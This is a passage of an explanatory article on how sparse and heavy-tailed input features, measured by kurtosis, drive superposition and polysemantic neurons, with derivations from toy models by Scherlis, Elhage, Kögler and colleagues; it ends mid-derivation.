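# How Sparse and Heavy-Tailed Inputs Make Neurons Polysemantic

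## Features, neurons, sparsity and kurtosis

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In many of those layers, each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed activation function to the result. A common activation function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is easiest to understand when it is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single property of the input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties and are called polysemantic.

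Since 2022, theoretical work has linked polysemantic neurons to the statistics of the input. In small models trained on artificial data, where the experimenter knows every property in the input, making those properties rarer usually makes more of them share neurons. In some models, giving the properties more extreme values has much the same effect.

A much-cited polysemantic neuron is found in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization, which adjusts an image until the neuron fires strongly, produces the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shape common to all three. Language models have such neurons too. *DUNE* (2026) describes one in Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, that responds to passages about chemistry,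 biology and software.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a neuron for the concept "blue". Its value is large and positive when the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise, and changing that value by hand moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Someone tracing how a network works could treat that neuron as a part with one function. Polysemantic neurons make the tracing much harder. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

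### What counts as a feature

These properties are called features, a term that is hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second, properties that people understand, would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might rely on but that no chemist has named. The paper tentatively settles on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

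In a toy model, the experimenter generates each input as a list of N numbers, and each number is a feature by construction. We can therefore determine whether a neuron mixes features, which we often can't do in a real network.

The toy models also assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction. If the layer has D dimensions, feature i has a direction wᵢ, which is a list of D numbers, and the layer's activations are the sum

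h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input. Neurons are the coordinate axes of this D-dimensional space. The axes matter only because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. In a word embedding, which has no such function, an engineer could rotate all the activations, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have an identical model with entirely different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues therefore tend to reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something in the architecture singles out the axes.

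### Rotation and overlap

Two neurons are enough to show how mixing arises. Their activations can be drawn as points in a plane, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis. If feature a has direction (1, 0) and feature b has direction (0, 1), neuron 1 carries only the value of a and neuron 2 carries only the value of b, so both are monosemantic.

Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 1 now receives 0.71a − 0.71b and neuron 2 receives 0.71a + 0.71b, so each neuron responds to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, so projecting the activations onto the direction of a gives exactly a, whatever the value of b. The network has lost no information, and the right rotation separates the two features again.

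When feature directions overlap, projection no longer recovers each feature exactly. Suppose the same plane represents three features with directions 120 degrees apart. Feature a has direction (0, 1), b has (−0.87, −0.5) and c has (0.87, −0.5). Neuron 1 receives −0.87b + 0.87c and neuron 2 receives a − 0.5b − 0.5c, so both neurons again mix features. Projecting onto the direction of a also gives a − 0.5b − 0.5c. If b alone is present with value 1, the reading for a is −0.5 when it should be 0. Rotation can't remove this error, called interference, because a plane can contain only two directions at right angles. Representing more features than there are dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions, is called superposition.

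*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction but studies only the overlapping case. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines superposition by the angles between feature directions and by the recoverability of the features. Its definition leaves out neurons because a rotation changes what each neuron responds to but preserves the angles.

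Superposition in a layer of neurons makes some of them polysemantic, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes, but a polysemantic neuron need not come from superposition. The research post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an example of rotation in a network with four ReLU neurons trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution uses the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so its neurons respond to x + y or x − y, and therefore to both x and y. The network has four neurons for only two quantities, so a shortage of neurons did not cause this. One could also argue that x + y and x − y are the real features, in which case the neurons are not polysemantic.

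Most of the theory linking sparse inputs to polysemantic neurons predicts only when features will share dimensions. Showing that they will also share neurons requires a further argument about how the feature directions line up with the neuron axes.

### Activation probability and kurtosis

Two numbers describe the relevant statistics of a feature. Its activation probability p is the chance that the feature is nonzero on a given input, and a sparser feature has a lower p. (Elhage and colleagues quote the sparsity S = 1 − p, so their S = 0.99 means p = 0.01.) Its kurtosis κ is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance:

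κ = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])²,

where μ is the mean of x. Multiplying a feature by a constant leaves κ unchanged. A Gaussian variable has κ = 3 whatever its variance. The lowest possible value is 1, which belongs to a variable that takes two values equally often. Many statistics texts quote excess kurtosis, κ − 3, and *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* accordingly puts the minimum at −2 and the uniform distribution at −1.2, which correspond to κ = 1 and κ = 1.8. Throughout, κ describes a feature, which is a different matter from the kurtosis of a neuron's own activations.

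Textbooks used to describe kurtosis as the "peakedness" of a distribution. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that it indicates almost nothing about the peak and can be interpreted unambiguously only in terms of the tails, as the variable's tendency to produce outliers. This seems at first to conflict with the claim that sparse features, which have a large spike at zero, have high kurtosis.

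The calculation resolves the tension. Following Scherlis and colleagues, let x equal a random variable z with probability p and 0 otherwise, where z has mean zero and the choice between them is independent of z. The mean of x is then also zero. Since x contributes to any average only on the fraction p of inputs where it is nonzero,

E[x²] = p E[z²] and E[x⁴] = p E[z⁴].

Dividing the fourth moment by the square of the variance gives

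κ = p E[z⁴] / (p² E[z²]²) = Kurt[z] / p.

The numerator shrinks in proportion to p and the denominator in proportion to p², so κ grows without limit as the feature becomes rarer. For example, a feature with p = 0.01 is zero on 99 inputs out of 100. If it is +v or −v with equal chance when active, v must be 10 for the feature to have unit variance. Each active value is then ten standard deviations from the mean, and these values supply the whole fourth moment, 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100. The zeros add nothing to that moment, but they shrink the variance enough to make an ordinary nonzero value an outlier.

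The formula gives these values of κ for four choices of z. The Laplace distribution is symmetric, and its density falls off exponentially on either side of zero, so it yields large values more often than a Gaussian does.

| Distribution of z | κ | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign (+v or −v) | 1/p | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Uniform on (−v, v) | 1.8/p | 1.8 | 3.6 | 18 | 180 |
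| Gaussian | 3/p | 3 | 6 | 30 | 300 |
| Laplace | 6/p | 6 | 12 | 60 | 600 |

Sparsity and heavy tails are separate properties. A Laplace feature with p = 1 has κ = 6 although it is practically never zero. A random-sign feature that is zero half the time is much sparser but has κ = 2, below the Gaussian value of 3. A Gaussian feature with p = 0.5 also has κ = 6, so a theory in which only kurtosis matters must make the same predictions for it as for the dense Laplace feature. How sparse a feature must be for κ to exceed 3 depends on the distribution of z. A random-sign feature has to be active on fewer than a third of inputs and a uniform one on fewer than 60%, while a Gaussian feature exceeds 3 as soon as it has any zeros.

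Lowering p while keeping z fixed always raises κ in this formula, so an experiment that varies only p cannot show whether rarity or kurtosis caused the result. Separating the two requires comparing features with equal κ and different p, or equal p and different κ.

The formula also needs z to have mean zero, and the best-known toy model breaks that condition. Elhage and colleagues draw active features uniformly from 0 to 1, so the mean of x is p/2. This hardly matters at small p. The exact kurtosis is about 178 for p = 0.01, against 180 in the table, and about 16.3 for p = 0.1, against 18. The difference is larger for dense features. At p = 0.5 the kurtosis is about 2.4, below the Gaussian value, while the formula for symmetric values gives 3.6. Kurtosis even falls at first as the feature becomes sparser, from 1.8 at p = 1 to about 1.7 at p = 0.8. Shi and colleagues rightly warn against applying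 results about fourth moments to another model without first checking centring.

### Three things called heavy-tailed

Writers on this subject use "heavy-tailed" for a feature that is often zero, for a feature that sometimes takes extreme values, and for an uneven spread of frequencies across features. Here, a feature is heavy-tailed if its kurtosis κ is above 3, whether because it is usually zero, because its nonzero values are sometimes extreme, or both. Probability theory normally uses the term more strictly, for tails that fall off more slowly than an exponential. Sparse random-sign features and Laplace variables are not heavy-tailed in that stricter sense.

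In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), how often a feature is zero is set separately from how extreme it can be otherwise. Each feature is the product of an on-off switch, which is on with probability pᵢ, and a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The model also allows different choices for how pᵢ falls from the most common feature to the rarest. One that they study is a power law, pᵢ ∝ 1/i^α, where i is the feature's rank. They note that word frequencies in natural language follow such a law, known as Zipf's law.

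A power law of this sort describes the whole collection of features. With 1,000 features, α = 1 and one active feature per input on average, the most common feature is active on about 13% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.013%. If 1,000 random-sign features all have p = 0.01, they don't follow a power law, but each has κ = 100. So heavy-tailed word frequencies are not, by themselves, evidence about the kurtosis of any particular feature.

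### Why natural features might be sparse

The idea that natural inputs are made of sparse parts is older than deep learning. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, argued that a few descriptors from a much larger set can represent any given natural image, and that the active descriptors change from image to image. They wanted the distribution of each descriptor's activity to be sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails, so that a descriptor is usually at or near zero but occasionally takes extreme values.

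They then trained 144 basis functions, small patterns that add up to an image, on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural scenes. The training included a penalty that favoured sparse activity. Most of the resulting patterns were localised, oriented edges resembling the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. This supports sparse coding as an account of those cells, but it is less direct evidence about images, because the penalty itself pushed the system towards sparse activity.

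The usual argument that neural network features are sparse relies on examples. Elhage and colleagues observe that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and that most words in a text neither refer to Martin Luther King nor belong to a clause about music. Sparsity is much more obvious for specific features like these than for broad properties such as the language of a text, which may be the same for every word of a document and for most documents in a collection. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call the sparsity of natural variables a long-standing hypothesis, and say that the few features then known in language models suggest high sparsity. Counting how often a trained model's features are active is harder than citing examples, because researchers must first find the features.

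## How kurtosis decides whether features share dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues built a toy model simple enough to work out the best arrangement of features by hand. In it, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis κ is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. This calculation is the source of the claim that heavy tails, and not only rarity, favour superposition.

### A network that sums squares

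The model has N input features x₁, …, x_N. They are independent, and each has mean zero, variance 1 and the same kurtosis. The network has to compute a single number from them,

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + v_N x_N²,

where the positive number vᵢ sets the importance of feature i. It has only D neurons, fewer than N. Feature i enters the neurons along its direction wᵢ, each neuron squares the value it receives, and the output is the sum of the squares plus a trainable constant b. With N neurons the task would be trivial, because each neuron could take one feature and square it.

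The sum of the squares is the squared length of the activation vector x₁w₁ + … + x_N w_N. Multiplying it out gives the output ŷ:

ŷ = Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ² + 2 Σ_{i<j} (wᵢ·wⱼ) xᵢxⱼ + b.

The target contains only squares, but the output includes a product xᵢxⱼ unless the directions of features i and j are at right angles.

The network minimises the expected squared error, and the best b cancels the average error. What remains is

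ŷ − y = Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)(xᵢ² − 1) + 2 Σ_{i<j} (wᵢ·wⱼ) xᵢxⱼ.

Since the features are independent and have mean zero, each term in this expression has mean zero and is uncorrelated with all the others. The expected squared error is therefore just the sum of the terms' variances. The variance of xᵢ² is E[xᵢ⁴] − 1, which is κ − 1, and the variance of xᵢxⱼ is 1. Letting the second sum run over ordered pairs, so that each pair counts twice, gives the formula in the paper:

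L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

Scherlis and colleagues interpret the two sums as penalties for two kinds of mistaken correlation. The output should correlate with each xᵢ² to a degree set by vᵢ, and the first sum penalises errors in the strength of these true correlations. The output should not correlate with any product xᵢxⱼ, and the second sum penalises any such correlations, which they call "hallucinated".

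Kurtosis multiplies only the first sum. For example, random-sign features with p = 0.01 are ±10 when active. The square xᵢ² is 100 on one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 99. The product xᵢxⱼ is ±100 on only one input in ten thousand and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1. A network that lets features i and j overlap therefore makes errors as large as one that ignores feature i, but a hundred times less often.

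This does not require features to be exactly zero on any input. A dense Laplace feature with unit variance is small on most inputs and large on a few, so its square has variance 5. Two independent features of this kind are seldom large together, and their product still has variance 1.

The effect of kurtosis depends on the squaring. Shi and colleagues show that if a network must instead reconstruct N uncorrelated, unit-variance features from D dimensions with a linear map, the total squared error is at least N − D, however heavy the tails. Keeping D features and dropping the rest achieves that minimum, so sharing dimensions can never do better. Average squared error in a linear model depends only on variances and covariances, so kurtosis can affect it only when something nonlinear is added.

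### Capacity

To find the best directions, Scherlis and colleagues treat the D dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature whose direction is at right angles to every other has capacity 1, and an ignored feature, with wᵢ = 0, counts as having capacity 0. For three equally long directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, each capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Capacity also has a statistical meaning. If we project the activations onto wᵢ to read feature i, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between that reading and the true value.

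The three capacities in the plane add up to 2, its number of dimensions. In general, capacities add up to at most D, so it is reasonable to think of capacity as a share of a dimension. The proof uses the matrix WᵀW, the N × N table of all the inner products wᵢ·wⱼ. If we scale row i to length 1, Cᵢ is the square of its i-th entry. All the rows lie in a subspace with at most D dimensions. The i-th entry of a unit vector in that subspace is at most the length of the projection of the i-th coordinate unit vector onto the subspace. Cᵢ is therefore at most the square of that length, and the N squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace.

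The sum reaches D only when the features fall into groups at right angles to one another and the directions inside each group are spread evenly over the dimensions it occupies. A feature with its own dimension counts as a group of one.

Shi and colleagues point out that capacity is identical to what Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality. They also caution that capacity describes only geometry, not how accurately a given decoder recovers a feature or whether the rest of the network uses it. It also doesn't describe single neurons, since rotating all the directions together changes the neurons' responses but none of the capacities.

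This matters when people use capacity to measure polysemanticity. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) adds up the capacities of the features in networks trained on a Boolean task, and takes a high total as a sign that neurons are more dedicated to single features. A high total does mean less overlap between features, but each neuron could still mix many features, so individual neurons need a separate check. A low total is also ambiguous, since it can come from unevenly spread directions. Scherlis and colleagues offer an alternative definition that first stretches the space to even out the directions. The capacities then add up to exactly D whenever the directions span the space. The two definitions agree at the optimum of the quadratic model.

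### Dividing the budget

Write nᵢ for ‖wᵢ‖², the strength with which the network represents feature i. By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the other features add up to nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1). The loss then splits into one piece per feature:

L = Σᵢ [(κ − 1)(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)].

For a given capacity, the best strength follows from setting the derivative with respect to nᵢ to zero:

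nᵢ = (κ − 1)vᵢCᵢ / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ).

A feature with a dimension of its own gets its full strength vᵢ. One with less room gets a weaker representation, because turning down its strength also turns down the interference. Putting the best strength back into the loss leaves a cost that depends only on capacity,

Lᵢ = 2(κ − 1)vᵢ²(1 − Cᵢ) / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ),

and the marginal return, meaning the rate at which this cost falls as the feature gets more capacity, is

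−dLᵢ/dCᵢ = 2(κ − 1)²vᵢ² / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ)².

The return is always positive, so the best allocation uses the entire budget of D. How it divides the budget depends on whether the return rises or falls with Cᵢ, which depends only on the sign of κ − 3 in the denominator.

If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with capacity and returns diminish. At κ = 9, the loss falls at a rate of 32vᵢ² when a feature first receives capacity, but at only 2vᵢ² as the feature nears full capacity. It therefore makes sense to spread capacity across features. In the best allocation, all the features that share dimensions have the same marginal return. Otherwise, moving a little capacity from a feature with a low return to one with a high return would reduce the loss.

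If κ is below 3, the marginal return on capacity increases as a feature gets more of it. At κ = 1.8, it rises from 0.32vᵢ² when the feature has no capacity to, again, 2vᵢ² when it has a full dimension. Whenever two features each have part of a dimension, the network can do better by moving capacity from one to the other until the first has none or the second has a full dimension. The best allocation gives the D most important features a dimension each and ignores the rest.

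This argument still has to show that some set of directions can produce the chosen capacities and strengths. Scherlis and colleagues solve the budget problem first, then check that such directions exist. Equal marginal returns mean that nᵢ/Cᵢ is the same for every feature that shares, which is exactly the condition that evenly spread directions satisfy. They also prove that evenly spread directions exist for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to D, so the solution is achievable.

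### Why the Gaussian value is the threshold

Writing the loss in terms of matrices shows where the number 3 comes from. Let A be the difference between WᵀW and the diagonal matrix with entries v₁, …, v_N. The diagonal entries of A are the errors in the true correlations, and the off-diagonal entries are the overlaps. The loss weights each squared diagonal entry by κ − 1 and each squared off-diagonal entry by 2, so the two weights are equal when κ = 3.

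At κ = 3 the two penalties are equal, and the loss is twice the sum of the squared entries of A, which is twice the squared Frobenius distance between WᵀW and the diagonal target. With D neurons, WᵀW has rank at most D. The closest such matrix to the target has the target's D largest entries on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so it keeps the D most important features. If several features tie for the last places, other matrices are equally close, including some in which the tied features share dimensions.

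Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, had already derived this loss for a different purpose. They wanted to know when gradient descent can recover the weights of one quadratic network by training another on its outputs. Their networks have no constant b, so their formula includes the square of the sum of A's diagonal entries, which fitting b removes. For features with unit variance, the rest of it is

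L = 2 Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² + (κ − 3) Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ².

The loss is therefore the Gaussian loss plus a correction proportional to the excess kurtosis. Light tails reduce the penalty on diagonal errors, which a network makes by ignoring features, and heavy tails increase it.

A bound in the same paper shows that in the light-tailed case, where κ is 3 or less, no arrangement has a lower loss than dropping the N − D least important features, whatever N and D are. Every squared entry of A then has a weight of at least κ − 1 in the loss, so the loss is at least κ − 1 times the squared Frobenius distance. That squared distance is at least the sum of vᵢ² over the N − D least important features, and dropping those features gives a loss of exactly κ − 1 times that sum.

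### Six features in three dimensions

With N = 6 features, D = 3 dimensions and all importances equal to 1, the network can give three features a dimension each and ignore the other three. Each ignored feature then adds κ − 1 to the loss, for a total of 3(κ − 1). Alternatively, the network can give all six features a capacity of 1/2. By the formula for Lᵢ, each feature then adds 2(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), for a total of 12(κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

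| κ | A feature with this κ | Dedicated dimensions | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Uniform, never zero | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | Gaussian, never zero | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | Uniform, p = 0.2 | 24 | 9.6 |
| 100 | Random sign, p = 0.01 | 297 | 11.8 |

As κ rises, the error from ignoring features grows without limit, while the error from sharing dimensions stays below 12. Part of the growth comes from the target's variance, which is 6(κ − 1). With dedicated dimensions, the error is always half of that variance, because the network misses half the features. With equal sharing, the error is 2/(κ + 1) of the variance, which is 71% at κ = 1.8, 20% at κ = 9 and 2% at κ = 100.

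At κ = 9, each shared feature has a strength of 0.8 instead of the target of 1. This weakening accounts for 1.9 of the total loss of 9.6, and interference accounts for 7.7.

Several arrangements give six features a capacity of 1/2 each in three dimensions. The features can form three pairs, each pair along its own line, or they can point along the six axes that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, so that every feature overlaps with all five others. Both arrangements have the same loss. In this model, kurtosis therefore determines whether features share dimensions, but not how many features each neuron mixes.

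For any N and D with equal importances, the cost of equal sharing divided by the cost of dedicated dimensions is

2 / (2 + (κ − 3)D/N).

This is below 1 exactly when κ is above 3, so the threshold is the same for every N and D, but the size of the advantage varies with them. At κ = 9, sharing reduces the loss by 60% with six features in three dimensions, by 71% with six in five, and by only 3% with 1,000 in 10. When features vastly outnumber dimensions, sharing makes little difference until κ is on the order of N/D, even though it is the best policy whenever κ is above 3.

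### Unequal importance

Features of equal importance are a special case. Suppose five of the six features still have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V, with κ = 9. The five then share the capacity the sixth does not use.

Comparing the marginal returns shows that the sixth feature should get no capacity when V is below 2/5.6, or about 0.36, which leaves the others with 3/5 each. It should get a whole dimension when V is above 8/4.4, or about 1.82, which leaves the others with 2/5 each. Between these thresholds, its capacity rises smoothly with V. It gets 0.12 if it is half as important as the others, 0.5 if it is equally important, and 0.82 if it is one and a half times as important.

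The sixth feature shares a dimension over a wider range of importance when the tails are heavier. As κ grows, the lower limit of this range falls towards zero and the upper limit rises towards 2.5, so a feature more than 2.5 times as important as the rest gets its own dimension here however heavy the tails are. As κ falls to 3, both limits approach V = 1. When κ is below 3, the feature jumps from being ignored to having a full dimension as soon as it becomes more important than the others.

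The formula for marginal returns also gives a simple test for when any sharing begins. The test starts from an all-or-nothing allocation that keeps the most important features. The marginal return on the first bit of capacity given to the most important ignored feature, with importance u, is (κ − 1)²u²/2. The marginal return on the last bit held by the least important kept feature, with importance v, is 2v². Sharing is therefore better than the all-or-nothing allocation if u is more than 2/(κ − 1) times v. At κ = 3, u would have to exceed v, which is impossible because the kept features are the most important ones. At κ = 9, u only has to be more than a quarter of v, and at κ = 180, which a uniform feature has when p = 0.01, more than about 1% of v.

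The threshold at κ = 3 therefore hardly constrains features that sparse. Whether a feature is dropped, shares a dimension or gets its own depends on its importance relative to the others.

### Sparsity and tails at equal kurtosis

The loss depends on the feature distribution only through κ, so sparsity can matter in this model only by raising κ. Sharing becomes optimal when κ passes 3, which happens when the activation probability falls below 0.6 for uniform values, 1/3 for random signs and 1 for Gaussian values. Laplace features should share even if they are never zero.

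Dense Laplace features and random-sign features with p = 1/6 both have κ = 6, so they should lead to the same arrangement with the same loss. This would be surprising if sparsity itself were the cause, because the random-sign features are zero on five inputs out of six.

The opposite comparison holds p fixed and changes the active values. The losses below are again for six equally important features in three dimensions, all with p = 0.5.

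| Active values | κ | Dedicated dimensions | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Uniform | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Gaussian | 6 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| Laplace | 12 | 33.0 | 10.2 |

Features with random signs should get dedicated dimensions and the other three kinds should share, although all four are active equally often.

### What trained networks do

Scherlis and colleagues trained the quadratic model with six features in three dimensions. They varied the sparsity of the features and the relative importance of one of them, and measured how much capacity that feature received. The results agreed well with the calculated phase diagram. As the feature's importance rose, its capacity jumped from 0 to 1 when the features were mildly sparse, but increased gradually between those values when they were sparser.

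They then replaced the squares with ReLU units and with GeLU units, which use a smoothed version of the ReLU. They changed the target to match, so that the network still computed a sum of the functions its neurons apply. They also ran each version with five dimensions instead of three. They found the same general pattern every time, with a sharp transition at low sparsity and a region of sharing at high sparsity. No one has derived a threshold of κ = 3 for the ReLU or GeLU versions, so these runs support the general pattern but not that specific threshold.

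In the same diagrams, the model of Elhage and colleagues, which has to reproduce every feature separately and uses a nonlinear readout to do so, shares dimensions over a wider range of conditions than the quadratic model. In a large part of its diagram, the capacity stays close to 1/2, presumably because features form antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, it keeps a feature in superposition even when that feature is orders of magnitude more important than any other. The quadratic model never does this, and neither does the model of Elhage and colleagues with six features in five dimensions.

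Sparse features share dimensions in both models, but the models differ in which features share and how. One likely reason is that their outputs differ. The quadratic model adds everything into a single number, so interference does harm only by changing the total. In a model that must output each feature, interference causes errors in particular outputs, and the readout can be trained to suppress it.

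The calculation also assumes that features are independent. If two features tend to occur together, the terms of the error become correlated and the loss does not split up as it does above. The calculation assumes squared error too, because another loss would involve other moments of the features. It finds the best possible arrangement, which training may not reach, as Shi and colleagues emphasise.

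### Changing the tail alone

The sparsity axis in these diagrams changes p and κ together, so the experiments cannot separate their effects. The original paper relies on the algebra for its claim that heavier tails produce sharing when sparsity stays the same.

The closest thing to a test came two years later, when Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of network in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*. Its neurons output only the sign of their input, +1 or −1, and its linear readout has to reconstruct all the features. The features are again independent, with mean zero and variance 1.

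They compare two solutions, similar to the two in the table for six features. In one, each of the D neurons represents a single feature and the network ignores the rest. In the other, a random rotation sets the directions, so every neuron responds to a mixture of all the features. In large networks, the average squared error per feature is 1 − (D/N)(E|x|)² for dedicated neurons, where E|x| is the average absolute value of a feature, and 1 − (D/N)(2/π) for the rotation. Dedicated neurons therefore have the lower error when E|x| is above its value for a Gaussian, √(2/π) or about 0.80, so the Gaussian is the boundary here too.

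For random-sign features, E|x| is √p, so dedicated neurons give lower error when p is above 2/π, or about 0.64. In simulations with 200 features and 200 neurons, training produced dedicated neurons at p = 0.7 and a random rotation at p = 0.3. When active values are Gaussian, E|x| is never above the critical value. Kögler and colleagues prove that, for such features, gradient descent in large networks with fewer neurons than features converges to a random rotation at every p, with the same error as if the features had never been zero.

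At p = 0.7, random signs lead to dedicated neurons and Gaussian values lead to mixed ones. The features are zero equally often in both cases, so the difference comes from the active values alone. The quadratic model also predicts this difference, since κ is 1.4 for random signs and 4.3 for Gaussian values.

The random-sign simulations support the kurtosis claim less than they seem to. They had as many neurons as features, and in that case a rotation does not make any features share dimensions. The evidence for actual sharing comes from the formulas and the theorem.

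The other reason is that kurtosis does not decide the outcome in the sign-unit network. Dense uniform features and random-sign features with p = 0.56 both have κ = 1.8, but the uniform features have E|x| = 0.87 and should get dedicated neurons, while the random-sign features have an E|x| of only 0.75, which favours the random rotation. Making Gaussian features rarer also changes nothing in this network, whereas in the quadratic model it makes sharing steadily more worthwhile. In both models, the shape of the active values matters at fixed p and light tails favour dedicated neurons, but the statistic that measures the tail depends on the activation function and the loss.

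The same simulations show that training can miss the best arrangement, at least for a while. With random signs and p = 0.8, the error quickly fell to the level of the random rotation, plateaued, and later dropped to the level of dedicated neurons. The plateau lasted longer when p was closer to 0.64. Stopping training on the plateau would have left mixed neurons in a network whose best solution has none.

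A second result concerns neurons' receptive fields, the patterns of input to which they respond. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) analyses a model in which the shape of the input distribution can change while the variances and correlations stay fixed. If the inputs' excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, a neuron learns a localised field, with its weights concentrated on a small part of the input. If it is sufficiently positive, the neuron does not. As in the quadratic model, light tails make each neuron more specialised. But kurtosis here describes raw inputs such as pixels, and the argument does not depend on a shortage of dimensions.

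Neither result tests the prediction in its original setting, a network with too few dimensions, where features must either share dimensions or be dropped. The p = 0.5 table above would serve as a design for such an experiment, with random-sign features in one set of runs and Laplace features in the other. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) has some of the necessary controls. It uses the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues and treats the probability that a feature is active separately from the mean and variance of its active values. The mean and variance do not determine how heavy the tail is, so a clean test would also have to vary the fourth moment while holding them constant.

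## Why rare features interfere cheaply when the readout is nonlinear

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues, unlike the quadratic network, is a model of storage. A layer compresses N feature values into D numbers, and a readout tries to recover them. The compression is linear,

h = Wx,

where column i of the matrix W is the feature direction wᵢ. The readout uses the same matrix again, adds a trainable bias bᵢ for each feature and applies a ReLU:

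x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

For a single feature this works out as

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

The term with xᵢ is the signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. Training minimises the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ. Each feature is active independently with probability p, and its value when active is uniform between 0 and 1. The compressed layer has no activation function, so the model describes how features share dimensions rather than neurons.

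### Why a linear readout ignores sparsity

If we remove the ReLU, the best biases cancel the average errors and the expected loss becomes

L = σ² Σᵢ Iᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)²],

where σ² = p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of a feature. As in the quadratic network, the first term in the brackets penalises errors of strength and the second penalises overlap.

The activation probability p appears only in σ², which multiplies the whole loss. Rarer features interfere less often, but the network also gains less often from representing them, and the two effects cancel. The best W is therefore the same at every p. A bound like the one in the previous section shows that no linear network can do better than one that keeps the D most important features and drops the rest.

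### Inputs with one active feature

The ReLU breaks this cancellation. To see how, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number s of features active at once:

L = Σₛ P(s) Lₛ,

where P(s) is the probability that exactly s features are active and Lₛ is the average loss on such inputs. With five features and p = 0.05, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one and only 2% have more. An empty input costs nothing unless a bias is positive. When features are this rare, most of the loss a network can avoid therefore comes from inputs with one active feature.

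Suppose only feature j is active, with value v. Every other output should be zero, and output i is ReLU((wᵢ·wⱼ)v + bᵢ). If the two directions have a negative inner product and the bias is zero or below, the ReLU returns exactly zero, so the interference causes no error. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the ReLU changes the false reading of −0.5 to 0. Two dimensions are therefore enough to read out all three features exactly, as long as they occur one at a time.

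The readout fails when the features occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, using the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red (one third of full red, with no green or blue) has the same position in the plane as a salmon (full red, with two thirds each of green and blue), so no readout can tell them apart. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the primaries are ever present.

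Interference from positive overlap is harder to remove, because a false reading above zero passes through the ReLU. A negative bias can push small readings below zero, but it also lowers the output when the feature is active. The network can partly make up for that by lengthening the feature's vector.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store feature 1 exactly and ignore feature 2. Its best guess for feature 2 is then the mean, p/2, and the expected squared error is the variance,

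p/3 − p²/4.

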